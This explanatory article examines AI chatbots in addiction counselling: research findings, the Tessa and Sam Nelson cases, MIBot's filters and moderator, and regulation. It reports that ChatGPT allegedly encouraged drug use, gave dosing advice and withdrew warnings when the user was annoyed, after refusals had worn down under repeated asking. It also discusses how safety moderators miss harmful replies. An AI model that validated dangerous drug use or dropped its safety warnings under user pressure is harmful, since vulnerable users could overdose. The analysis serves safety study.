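In a 2024 study, researchers had ChatGPT and Meta's Llama 2 answer real questions about substance use from recovery forums on Reddit, then asked clinicians to rate the answers. The clinicians often found them warm, empathetic and of high quality. But Brenda Curtis of the National Institutes of Health, a co-author of the study, explains in Filter's *Harm Reduction Without Humans?* that some answers endorsed detoxing at home when the person needed medical supervision, gave the wrong helpline or failed to respond properly to suicidal thoughts.

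The error about detox could kill someone, because a heavy drinker who stops suddenly can have fatal seizures. If such an error were rare, it would barely affect an average rating. Curtis worries that the warmth makes such errors worse, because people trust an answer that sounds compassionate and well informed.

An earlier study, *Can we use ChatGPT for Mental Health and Substance Use Education?*, examined both the content and the wording of GPT-4's answers. The answers seemed evidence-based, but they were often hard to read and occasionally used stigmatising language. When the model could browse the web, it still wrote in a confident, academic tone, even though it consulted few scientific articles and its sources were generally of lower quality than those an expert would choose.

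Of the faults reported in these studies, stigmatising language is the most like a poor reflection, because labelling a client counts as confrontation in motivational interviewing. Someone who asks how to cut down and reads a reply about "addicts" may feel judged even if the advice is correct. However, the study examined educational material and did not measure how readers reacted.

More recent answers seem to have a different weakness. Petrova (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools answer addiction questions accurately but lack medical nuance*, describes an evaluation in the journal *Drug and Alcohol Dependence* that found chatbots' answers mostly agreed with national guidelines but lacked the detail a particular person would need. Sound general advice can be wrong for an individual. For example, cutting down at home is reasonable for many drinkers but risky for someone who had a seizure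 the last time they cut down.

None of these studies gives a reliable rate of dangerous answers for the assistants people use now. Newer models have replaced GPT-4, Llama 2 and the 2024 version of ChatGPT. A more recent stress test gives a rate, but for medical emergencies in general. Clinicians wrote 60 cases in 21 areas of medicine, and OpenAI's system gave 960 responses to them. It failed to recognise more than half of the high-risk emergencies, according to a legal complaint that PPC Land's *Parents sue OpenAI after ChatGPT drug advice killed their son* (2026) summarises. The missed emergencies included respiratory failure, which causes many overdose deaths. But the plaintiffs chose this study because it helps their case, and 960 responses to 60 cases are much less informative than responses to 960 different cases would be.

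### The withdrawal of Tessa

A chatbot for a related condition had already failed in public. In May 2023, the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, withdrew Tessa, a chatbot it offered to people worried about their eating, after Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had recovered from an eating disorder, posted its replies online. Tessa had given her tips on losing weight and counting calories, which are common health advice but can worsen an eating disorder. A comparable mistake in addiction would be advising someone who has just stopped drinking to have only one glass of wine with dinner.

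Researchers originally designed Tessa with scripted replies, and in a randomised trial with 700 women it reduced concerns about weight and shape. The company that ran it later added a feature that generated answers to users' questions, so people in 2023 were using a different version from the one tested in the trial.

Maxwell recognised the advice as harmful because she had followed similar advice when she was ill, but someone still ill might have welcomed it. Her screenshots show that Tessa gave the advice, but not that it made anyone's eating disorder worse. They also don't show how often Tessa gave such advice, since people testing a chatbot tend to post its worst replies.

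### Sam Nelson and ChatGPT

The best-documented case involving drugs is that of Sam Nelson, a Californian student who died in May 2025, aged 19, after taking alcohol, Xanax (a sedative) and kratom. Insurance Journal's *California Suit Claims OpenAI Chatbot Gave Advice That Led to Fatal Overdose* (2026) describes kratom as a herbal product with opioid-like effects. Nelson had been asking ChatGPT about drugs for around 18 months. His mother, Leila Turner-Scott, at first blamed only the drugs. She then read his conversations and shared them with the news site SFGate, and in May 2026 she and her husband sued OpenAI.

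The table separates what journalists and the screenshots in the complaint report from the conversations from what the parents and their lawyers allege.

| | What the conversations show | What the parents' side alleges |
|---|---|---|
| First questions about drugs | ChatGPT refused and told him to ask a health professional | Fixed rules in the older model made it refuse |
| Later questions | It gave personal advice on dosage and effects, and sometimes encouraged him | OpenAI removed safeguards to keep users engaged |
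| Xanax on the last night | It warned that the mixture might be unsafe, then recommended an amount | It gave no basic warning that the mixture could be fatal |
| His death | A conversation can't show what he took afterwards | He would be alive if not for ChatGPT's flawed programming |

The lawyers' claim that ChatGPT gave no warning is the easiest to check, and it seems to be wrong. One of them says in Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death* that ChatGPT recommended the combination without even the most basic warning. ABA Journal's *Parents accuse ChatGPT of assisting in son’s drug-induced death* repeats the allegation. But The Star reports that ChatGPT's reply began "Be careful". According to PPC Land, the parents' own complaint says that ChatGPT had told Nelson earlier in the same conversation that mixing such drugs is "how people stop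 breathing".

A weaker version of the criticism still holds, because ChatGPT followed its warning with a recommended amount "if you're gonna do it anyway", which could easily suggest the danger was manageable. According to the complaint, Nelson later had blurred vision and hiccups, and ChatGPT offered more troubleshooting instead of telling him to get medical help.

OpenAI called the death heartbreaking. In a statement to CBS News for *Their son died of a drug overdose after consulting ChatGPT*, the company said that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical or mental health care, that Nelson used a version that is no longer available, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards with help from clinicians. OpenAI released that version, GPT-4o, in May 2024 and retired it in February 2026. The company didn't dispute in its statement that the conversations took place, so the disagreement is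 mainly about what caused the death and who is responsible.

By mid-May 2026, OpenAI had filed only one legal response to this wave of lawsuits, in a case about Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after discussing it with ChatGPT. The company denied causing his death. It also argued that ChatGPT is a service, so laws on defective products don't apply, and that forbidding it to discuss self-harm would violate the right to free speech.

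Most of this concerns dangerous information, which is a different problem from a reflection that misreads someone. But some replies clearly validated drug use. For example, Filter reports that ChatGPT wrote "Hell yes, let's go full trippy mode" and then suggested how to make Nelson's next trip more intense. A counsellor who said that would be violating the principles of MI.

Even so, it isn't clear that ChatGPT made Nelson less willing to change. That same month he told his mother about his drug use, went to a clinic and agreed on a treatment plan. She found him dead the next day. If his ambivalence changed as quickly as Daeppen describes, he may have wanted treatment in the afternoon and to get high at night, with a chatbot available at both times.

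### How refusals turned into encouragement

The complaint blames the change in ChatGPT's behaviour on the switch to GPT-4o. According to PPC Land, one screenshot shows ChatGPT refusing to answer a question about drugs in April 2024, the month before the new model came out. The complaint says that OpenAI told the model in new written guidance to "inform - not influence" on subjects including drug use, and not to seem "judgmental" or "preachy".

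This guidance sounds a lot like MI, in which counsellors are also told not to preach, but MI counsellors steer the conversation towards change. An assistant that avoids judging but doesn't steer could answer questions about getting high as helpfully as questions about quitting.

Nelson's persistence could also explain the change. A model's replies vary by chance, so someone who keeps asking will sometimes get an answer that the model usually refuses to give. If it refused 95% of the time and each attempt were independent, someone who asked 50 times would have a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of getting at least one answer. The model would then have an example in the conversation to follow and would probably refuse less often. According to the complaint, Nelson was sending about 1,400 messages a month by the end, or nearly 50 a day.

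OpenAI's records could help separate the two explanations, which could both be true. If the new model was responsible, refusals should have fallen suddenly across all users in May 2024. If persistence mattered more, they should have fallen gradually within long conversations, with both the old and new models.

The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT quickly reversed itself when Nelson showed even mild displeasure with its advice. A counselling chatbot should give way when a client says it has misread their feelings, because only the client knows what they feel. But it should not withdraw a warning about a drug interaction because the client is annoyed, since annoyance is no evidence that the mixture is safe. Training a model on users' approval, as in the experiment by Williams and colleagues, gives it an incentive to back down in both cases.

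According to the complaint, ChatGPT's memory made matters worse. It had stored that Nelson had a "severe" substance use disorder, and it allegedly used this to personalise its advice on drugs instead of referring him to treatment. The complaint also says the model could process only a limited amount of recent conversation, so it lost access to its earlier refusals. That limit can't easily explain its responses on the last night, when it had warned him about breathing in the same conversation.

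The parents' lawyers chose which screenshots to include in the 57-page complaint. The conversations ran to more than a thousand messages a month, so most of what ChatGPT wrote to Nelson must be missing, possibly including other occasions when it urged him to get help.

### Why lawsuits don't give a rate

By May 2026, families had brought more than two dozen lawsuits over chatbot conversations, most of them about suicide, delusions or violence. One of the first concerned Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who died by suicide after becoming obsessed with a Character.AI chatbot. It ended in a settlement, which doesn't establish what caused his death. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told the New York Times that finding a single cause is "just not possible in most cases".

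A count of lawsuits could greatly understate the number of people harmed. Turner-Scott learned what ChatGPT had told her son only because she could read his conversations. Most young people who ask a chatbot for help tell nobody. Someone who kept smoking because a chatbot talked them out of quitting would have no grounds to sue, and might never realize that the chatbot had influenced them.

Counting deaths that followed a chatbot conversation about drugs would instead overstate the harm. About 80,000 people died of drug overdoses in the United States in 2024, by official estimates. If one in 50 of them had recently asked a chatbot about drugs, 1,600 families could find a disturbing conversation on a dead relative's phone, even if no chatbot had affected what anyone took. People who take more risks with drugs are also likely to ask more questions about them.

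Nelson's case shows that a leading assistant could encourage drug use over many months in someone whose drug problem it had apparently recorded. That failure would justify fixing the assistant even if he would have taken the same drugs without it. To estimate how often such advice leads to an overdose, researchers would have to compare people who got it with similar people whom the assistant refused. Companies that run chatbots have both groups' conversations but usually don't know what happened to the users.

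### What people get from asking

Reports of benefit are harder to find, partly because people who drink less after talking to a chatbot have no reason to sue and seldom make the news. Curtis thinks general assistants could help people in recovery find information and services, get emotional support and practise skills from their treatment. They are cheap, easy to reach and anonymous, which matters to people who are ashamed of their drug use. But Curtis describes these benefits as potential, and she wants strict safeguards before anyone relies on these assistants.

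People who use drugs have shown interest in chatbots designed for them. The British charity Cranstoun developed one, Drugbot, with a digital health company, and a moderator of Reddit's main drug forum pinned it for members to try. Filter reports that users asked for an easier way to find local support and that the developers added a tool for this. Cranstoun's Paige Hoe says that some people feel safer asking a bot first, and that it can then guide them to human services. If that is common, a chatbot could bring people closer to treatment. But Hoe works for the charity that developed Drugbot, and requests for a service finder don't show how many people went on to use a service.

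Lana Durjava of the International Network of People Who Use Drugs is more doubtful. She worries that AI's conclusions are too general for a particular person's situation, and she wants people to check its replies.

Nelson was trying to stay safe when he first asked ChatGPT about kratom. He said he could find little information online and didn't want to take too much by accident. His parents want the court to make OpenAI refuse all questions about illicit drugs. Such a rule would have stopped the worst replies he received, but it would also turn away people who are trying not to overdose, and some of them would ask a friend or a forum instead. Whether they would be safer depends on how good that advice is, and nobody seems to have measured where people go after a chatbot refuses.

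## How developers and regulators have limited the risk

A chatbot has to discuss smoking to help people quit, so developers of counselling chatbots can't block the topic and have to control what the chatbot writes about it. The Toronto researchers have built or proposed six safeguards for MIBot since 2022, and other teams have tried different ones. Few of these teams have measured how much harm their safeguards prevent.

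### Fixed questions and a chance to object

The 2022 versions of MIBot limited risk by having the model write only the reflections between fixed questions, so it could not start giving advice about medication. The model based each reflection on the client's latest answer, which kept one bad reflection from leading to another. The chatbot also asked permission to talk about smoking and ended the conversation if the client said no. Ali and colleagues gave up much of this protection when they let the model write everything the chatbot said.

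MIBot asked "Did that make sense?" after most reflections, which gave clients a chance to object. Brown and colleagues let people answer in their own words, so a client could type a full correction. That might help the researchers improve the next version, but it didn't help the client, because MIBot never tried a second reflection.

### A filter that was right 70% of the time

The researchers then added a filter. They trained BERT, a language model from Google, on 740 good and bad reflections to predict whether a new one followed motivational interviewing (MI). A generator can write many reflections on the same answer, so the program can discard those the filter rejects. The filter correctly classified 71 of 101 test examples (70.3%).

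How much this helps depends on how good the reflections were to begin with. If a share *h* of them are acceptable, and the filter is right with probability *a* on good and bad reflections alike, the acceptable share of those it passes is

*h* × *a* / [*h* × *a* + (1 − *h*) × (1 − *a*)]

Raters had accepted 55% of the generator's reflections. Out of every 1,000, the filter would pass 385 of the 550 acceptable ones and 135 of the 450 poor ones. Poor reflections would fall from 45% of the original 1,000 to 26% of the 520 that passed, but the filter would also discard 165 acceptable ones.

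The table shows what the same filter would do for better generators.

| Acceptable before the filter | Acceptable after it | Reflections discarded |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 74% | 48% |
| 90% | 95% | 34% |
| 98% | 99% | 31% |

To make the 2022 generator's output 95% acceptable, the filter would have had to be right about 94% of the time.

These figures assume that the filter was equally accurate on good and poor reflections, but Brown and colleagues published only its overall accuracy. A strict filter that passed half of the good reflections and caught 94% of the poor ones would have the same 70% accuracy, and 92% of the reflections it passed would be acceptable. A lenient filter that passed 90% of the good ones and caught 46% of the poor ones would also be 70% accurate, but only 67% of the reflections it passed would be acceptable. The strict filter would need about 3.3 attempts per reflection,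 compared with about two for a filter equally accurate on both kinds. The extra attempts matter little when a program writes the reflections, so the strict filter would have been the better choice.

The filter could also have made the question "Did that make sense?" more useful. If MIBot had offered another reflection whenever a client said no, the second one would have been acceptable nearly three times in four, or somewhat less often if the answer being reflected was one for which the generator tended to produce poor reflections.

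### Small models that a clinic can own

People who tell a chatbot that they drink at work may not want that message to pass through a technology company's servers. Partly for this reason, Brown and colleagues trained small models in 2024 to imitate GPT-4's reflections. A clinic could run these models itself.

The eight small models offered more privacy than GPT-4 but made more mistakes. Raters accepted between 85% and 97% of their reflections, compared with 100% of GPT-4's. The smallest model, with 124 million parameters, scored 90% for simple reflections and 85% for complex ones. At 85%, a conversation with five complex reflections has a 56% chance of containing at least one poor one.

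For the fully generative MIBot, the team went back to a company's model, GPT-4o, and used one fixed version throughout the study. But companies replace their models, and a prompt that clinicians have tested on one model may work differently on the next. A clinic that owns its model can avoid this by using the same one for as long as it likes.

The choice is easier now than in 2024. None of the ten models in the Bengaluru study confronted a client, and a clinic could download and run several of them itself.

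### Clinicians' instructions, and whether the model followed them

Ali and colleagues report that clinicians on the Toronto team read practice conversations and found that, besides guessing and planning prematurely, the chatbot wrote too much, used difficult words and brought up smoking before building any rapport. The team added an instruction for each of these additional problems. The final prompt also has an instruction to return to an earlier stage if the client becomes hesitant or defensive, but it contains no more direct guidance on what to do after a bad reflection.

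The team revised the prompt until its members were informally satisfied with the practice conversations, so it has no measurement of how much each instruction helped. The model also didn't always follow the instructions. In the conversation that Ali and colleagues published in full, MIBot used the banned phrases "It sounds like" and "It seems like" four times. It also wrote more than ten times as many words as the smoker, despite an instruction not to talk more than the client.

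Neither lapse seems harmful, but a model that fails to follow these instructions could also fail to follow a more important one, such as not giving advice without permission.

### The moderator

The fully generative MIBot therefore has a second safeguard, which Ali and colleagues call the moderator. This other instance of GPT-4o checks the chatbot's latest reply, along with up to five recent exchanges. If the moderator flags the reply as harmful, the system rewrites it and checks the new version, for up to five attempts. In the study with 106 smokers, the moderator always accepted a reply by the fourth attempt.

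This shows that the process always finished, but not that it caught every harmful reply. A reply counted as acceptable if the moderator did not flag it, and the moderator checked for only two kinds of harm: explicitly encouraging the client to keep smoking, and encouraging physical self-harm. The table applies the moderator's labels for these harms and the chatbot's own instructions to some of the invented replies to the smoker who wants to stop but finds that only smoking calms them.

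| Fault | Reply | Would the moderator's labels apply? | Do the chatbot's instructions address it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validating use | It makes sense to keep the one thing that calms you. | Yes | Only through the general aim of change |
| Discouragement | Quitting would be too hard for you right now. | Possibly | Only through the general aim of change |
| Reversed meaning | You'd rather keep smoking, because it calms you. | Possibly, but it looks like a neutral reflection | No |
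| Confrontation | It isn't the only thing. That's an excuse. | No | Only through the request for empathy |
| Factual error | Cigarettes calm you because nicotine is a sedative. | No | No |
| Unfounded guess | You feel like a failure for needing cigarettes. | No | Only for guesses about nicotine use |
| Unasked advice | Try breathing exercises instead. | No | Yes |
| Planning too early | You want to stop, so you're ready to pick a date. | No | Yes |

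The moderator's prompt makes an exception for neutral reflections of what the client has said. This is sensible, because a counsellor has to be able to reflect what someone likes about smoking.

It is unclear how strict the moderator is. Ali and colleagues write that they designed it to be highly sensitive and expected many false alarms, but the prompt's instruction to flag a message only if it is "clearly in the category" should make it flag fewer. A moderator as sensitive as they intended may remove legitimate reflections and leave clients feeling that only their reasons to quit are welcome, while one that follows the prompt will miss subtler encouragement. Testing it on a few hundred replies that clinicians had already labelled would show how strict it is.

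Rewriting may also be less effective when clients need it most. If the moderator flagged one reply in 50 at random, only one reply in 125,000 would fail three times in a row and need a fourth attempt. If any reply in this study really took four attempts, some client messages probably lead the model to repeat the same fault.

The moderator also checks only what the chatbot writes. Two other monitors detect clients who deliberately derail the conversation and signs that either side wants to finish. None of the three is designed to detect mentions of suicide or withdrawal symptoms by the client. OpenAI's safeguards may catch some of these cases. Stopping smoking is rarely a medical emergency, but a version for heavy drinkers would also need a monitor that checks the client's messages for these warning signs.

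The six-rule check from 2024 would be a broader moderator, because it covers confrontation, exaggeration and false statements about smoking. Judging by the human ratings, it caught about 60% of poor reflections and wrongly rejected about 7% of good ones. If 2% of a chatbot's replies are poor, the check would reduce that to about 0.8%. The chance of at least one poor reply in a 20-reply conversation would fall from 33% to about 15%, and the chatbot would have to rewrite only about one reply in 13. These estimates are probably optimistic, because all the poor reflections in that test came from GPT-2 models, whose mistakes are easier to spot.

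### Choosing the technique before the words

Another approach is to have the model choose a counselling technique and then write a reply that fits it. Sun, Tang and colleagues did this in *Rethinking the Alignment of Psychotherapy Dialogue Generation with Motivational Interviewing Strategies* (2024), using categories from the MISC such as reflection and affirmation. A developer could use the method to rule out confrontation and to check which technique the model chose.

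Six MI experts thought the guided replies fitted the conversation and the principles of MI better than unguided ones. But when 55 laypeople rated replies from GPT-4, they found the unguided ones more empathic. On one set of conversations, unguided replies averaged 3.94 out of 5, guided replies 3.68, and human therapists' replies 2.92. The guided replies in that set were less than half as long as the unguided ones, and people may take a longer message as a sign of warmth. With Vicuna, a weaker model, laypeople preferred the guided replies.

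One example suggests that the lower ratings may be worth accepting. A smoker had cut down to five cigarettes a day. The unguided reply praised the smoker for finding a good rhythm and added, "keep doing what works best for you". The guided reply also praised the smoker but asked whether there were any changes they would like to make. Laypeople rated the unguided reply higher, while experts preferred the guided one. In MI terms, the unguided reply comes close to endorsing five cigarettes a day, yet a developer who relied on users' ratings would choose it.

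Later systems make more decisions before writing a reply. In *Schema-Guided Response Generation using Multi-Frame Dialogue State for Motivational Interviewing Systems* (2025), the program also selects which facts about the client to use in the reply. In *MIThinker* (2026), a model reasons about the client's state and chooses among eight strategies. Selecting facts might prevent some misreadings, but a reply can use the right technique and still be wrong about the client.

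The usual tests would not show whether a chatbot's reflections preserve the client's meaning. For example, *Few-shot Dialogue Strategy Learning for Motivational Interviewing via Inductive Reasoning* (2024) scores a system partly by how often it confronts, directs, warns or gives advice without permission. A polite reply that reversed the client's meaning would not count against the system on that measure.

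### Replies that experts write or approve

Experts can also write part of the conversation. In *Script-Strategy Aligned Generation*, Sun, de Wit and colleagues (2024) had fifteen people with psychology degrees write conversations about physical activity. In a test with 43 participants, language models that followed these scripts did better than both a purely scripted chatbot and an unguided model on empathy, relevance and keeping to therapeutic principles.

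Writing full scripts takes a lot of work, so the researchers also tried a version in which experts supplied only the main topics, key questions and some advice. In a ten-day trial with 21 people, it did about as well as the fully scripted version while using less than 40% as much expert-written content. The trial was too small to show that the two are equally good, and it involved conversations about exercise, which carry less risk than conversations about addiction.

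The strictest approach is to let the chatbot send only approved messages. *Building and Beta-Testing Be Well Buddy Chatbot* (Salyers, Bull and colleagues, 2025) describes a text-message service that answers questions about substance use this way. The team reviewed every answer for accuracy, empathy and tone, and a program chooses the one that best matches the question. If someone insults the chatbot's answers, it apologises and offers to try again, which is better than MIBot's response to a "no".

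Six members of Salyers and colleagues' team spent a day trying to break the service. They sent it 426 messages and got two wrong replies, both in Spanish, because the program had taken them from another service's library. With so few, the true error rate could be up to about 1.7%. They also found that people whose answers to a screening questionnaire showed a high risk of anxiety, depression or addiction got no warning or referral. The team says it fixed both faults.

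The missing referrals could have done more harm than most clumsy reflections, and reviewing the messages alone would not have revealed them. Approved answers prevent invented facts but not programming errors. They also can't reflect anything the writers did not anticipate.

Developers of scripted chatbots have often relied on careful content design to keep users safe, but few studies of those chatbots made safety a main outcome, according to *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*. Borsari and colleagues had staff try to provoke errors in the chatbot TAMI before giving it to smokers, and planned to keep revising it until at least 85% of users completed the whole conversation. Completion shows only that the program works, since a user can finish a conversation in which the chatbot repeatedly misunderstands them.

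### Checking conversations afterwards

If a clinician had to approve every reply before the client saw it, a chatbot would lose most of its advantage in cost and speed. Reading a sample of conversations later costs less and works well for common faults. If 2% of replies are poor, a reviewer who reads 150 of them has a 95% chance of finding at least one. For the same chance of finding a dangerous error that occurs once in 10,000 replies, the reviewer would have to read about 30,000. *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring* therefore proposes continuous, independent monitoring of mental-health chatbots by software. Such software will also miss some kinds of error, so people would still need to check some of the conversations it passes.

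*Safety and User Experience* provides some evidence from real use. In this exploratory trial, the researchers randomly assigned people to a generative mental-health tool with several layers of safeguards or to a rule-based one. All the generated text passed a safety review, and there were no serious or tool-related adverse events. This is encouraging, but such events may be rare in a small trial even without safeguards, and a safety review might not count a misread feeling as a failure. The researchers suggest removing the safeguards one at a time to find out which matter. A similar experiment with MIBot could start with simulated clients, so that no smoker would have to read the unfiltered replies.

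### The decision to test MIBot on smokers

In 2022, University of Toronto researchers tested a chatbot that they knew would give some people poor reflections. The university's research ethics board approved that study and the later one with the fully generative MIBot. All the participants were adults who had agreed to take part for payment. In the 2022 study, the researchers paid only those who also answered the survey a week later. Of the 532 people who correctly completed the first part, 517 did so, and their answers helped the researchers see whose confidence had fallen.

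This decision seems reasonable because the participants already smoked, most would have kept smoking without the study, and a short conversation was unlikely to do much harm. The potential benefit was also large, because many smokers never see a counsellor. Offering a quitline number to anyone whose confidence fell would have been a simple extra precaution.

The consent form for the later study is harder to defend. It warned that thinking about smoking might be stressful and temporarily increase the urge to smoke. It called the chance that the chatbot's replies would cause this "small but very unlikely", asked participants to mention it in their feedback if it happened, and said there were no other risks. But the 2024 paper, which shares several authors with the later study, had warned that poor reflections could move people with addictions further away from change. If the researchers believed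 that warning, they should have included it in the consent form.

Ali and colleagues wrote that they "make no claims" about the ability of MIBot, or of any current chatbot based on a language model, to deliver fully effective therapy. They also urged companies to work with mental-health experts and to test the long-term effects of such products before releasing them.

However, the researchers published MIBot's full prompt. This lets other researchers check their work, but anyone can also paste the prompt into a general assistant and use it without the moderator. The ethics board's approval covered the researchers' own studies and does not restrict such copies.

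### What the FDA has done so far

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to treat or diagnose a disease. According to *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (Moen, 2026), a page on an app company's website, the agency's list of authorised AI devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026, and none was a generative AI product for mental health.

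An FDA advisory committee discussed such products in November 2025. Moen writes that nothing public followed, but in August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI in all kinds of medical devices. In it, the agency asks for advice on how to assess the risks of these devices, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. The paper creates no new duties for developers.

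The advice has been plentiful and contradictory. *GenAI*, published by RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation, reports more than 500 comments. Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, reports that they came from patients, healthcare providers and device companies.

The FDA's paper suggests judging a device by how independently it acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports this approach but asks the agency to leave out software that doesn't meet the legal definition of a device.

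MIBot would rate high for independence, because no person checks its replies before the client reads them. The consequences of an error depend on the client. A wrong reflection about why a smoker likes cigarettes may do little harm, but a heavy drinker who is encouraged to stop overnight could die. A single rating for "addiction chatbots" would therefore be too strict for some and too lenient for others. Ratings would also work badly if regulators considered only the worst single reply, because a chatbot can do harm through many replies that each seem harmless.

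### State laws and European rules

Several American states have acted before the FDA. In 2025, Illinois passed the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which bars AI from conducting therapy with clients but lets licensed professionals use it for tasks such as paperwork. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000. The Act covers behavioural as well as mental health, so it probably applies to addiction counselling.

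The same year, Nevada passed a law that bars companies from presenting AI as able to provide mental or behavioural health care. Utah allows mental-health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are AI, and it limits what companies can do with the information users share.

These laws could keep out a chatbot that clinicians helped design and researchers tested on smokers, while leaving people free to use one developed without clinicians' help or such testing. MIBot's prompt describes the model as a counsellor and the conversation as a therapy session, so it would be hard to offer MIBot to the public in Illinois without a licensed professional conducting the sessions. A general assistant that nobody advertises as therapy probably falls outside the ban, although it can also talk to smokers about their smoking.

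The ban does protect people from companies that would sell an untested chatbot as a therapist. An exception for products with good trial results would keep much of that protection.

The European Union also regulates medical software according to its intended purpose. A company that claims its chatbot treats nicotine addiction is likely to need approval for it as a medical device, while a company whose chatbot offers only general encouragement may not.

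The EU's AI Act requires chatbots to make clear to users that they are talking to a machine. It also bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation in ways that distort their behaviour and cause significant harm. The Act doesn't list addiction as a vulnerability, though a severe case might count as a disability. A single careless reflection would be very unlikely to meet the standard for a ban, but a chatbot that learned to encourage drug use in the users who rewarded it might. Medical devices that need outside approval will also have to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include risk management and human oversight.

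### What the assistant companies promise

General assistants have far more users than any counselling chatbot, so their developers' policies may matter more than these laws. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that more than 170 clinicians had helped it improve ChatGPT's replies in sensitive conversations. The work focused on psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on AI. Substance use was not one of the priorities, although Sam Nelson had died five months earlier after asking ChatGPT about drugs.

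Two months later, OpenAI published principles for users under 18 that call for extra care with dangerous activities and substances. The principles would not have applied to Nelson, who was 19.

OpenAI's usage policies also forbid people to use its products for personalised medical advice unless a licensed professional is involved. This rule is mainly useful against businesses that build on OpenAI's models. It does little for someone who asks ChatGPT how much Xanax is safe, because that person needs a good answer whether or not the question breaks a policy.

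Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, goes further in its usage policy, revised in September 2025. Businesses that use its models to give consumers medical or mental-health guidance must disclose that they use AI and have a qualified professional review the content before consumers see it. Applied strictly to an addiction chatbot, the review requirement would rule out a fully generative design like MIBot's, in which the client is the first person to read each reply. But the requirement doesn't cover people who talk to Claude directly about their drinking. No clinician reads those replies, so these users depend on how Anthropic has trained the model.
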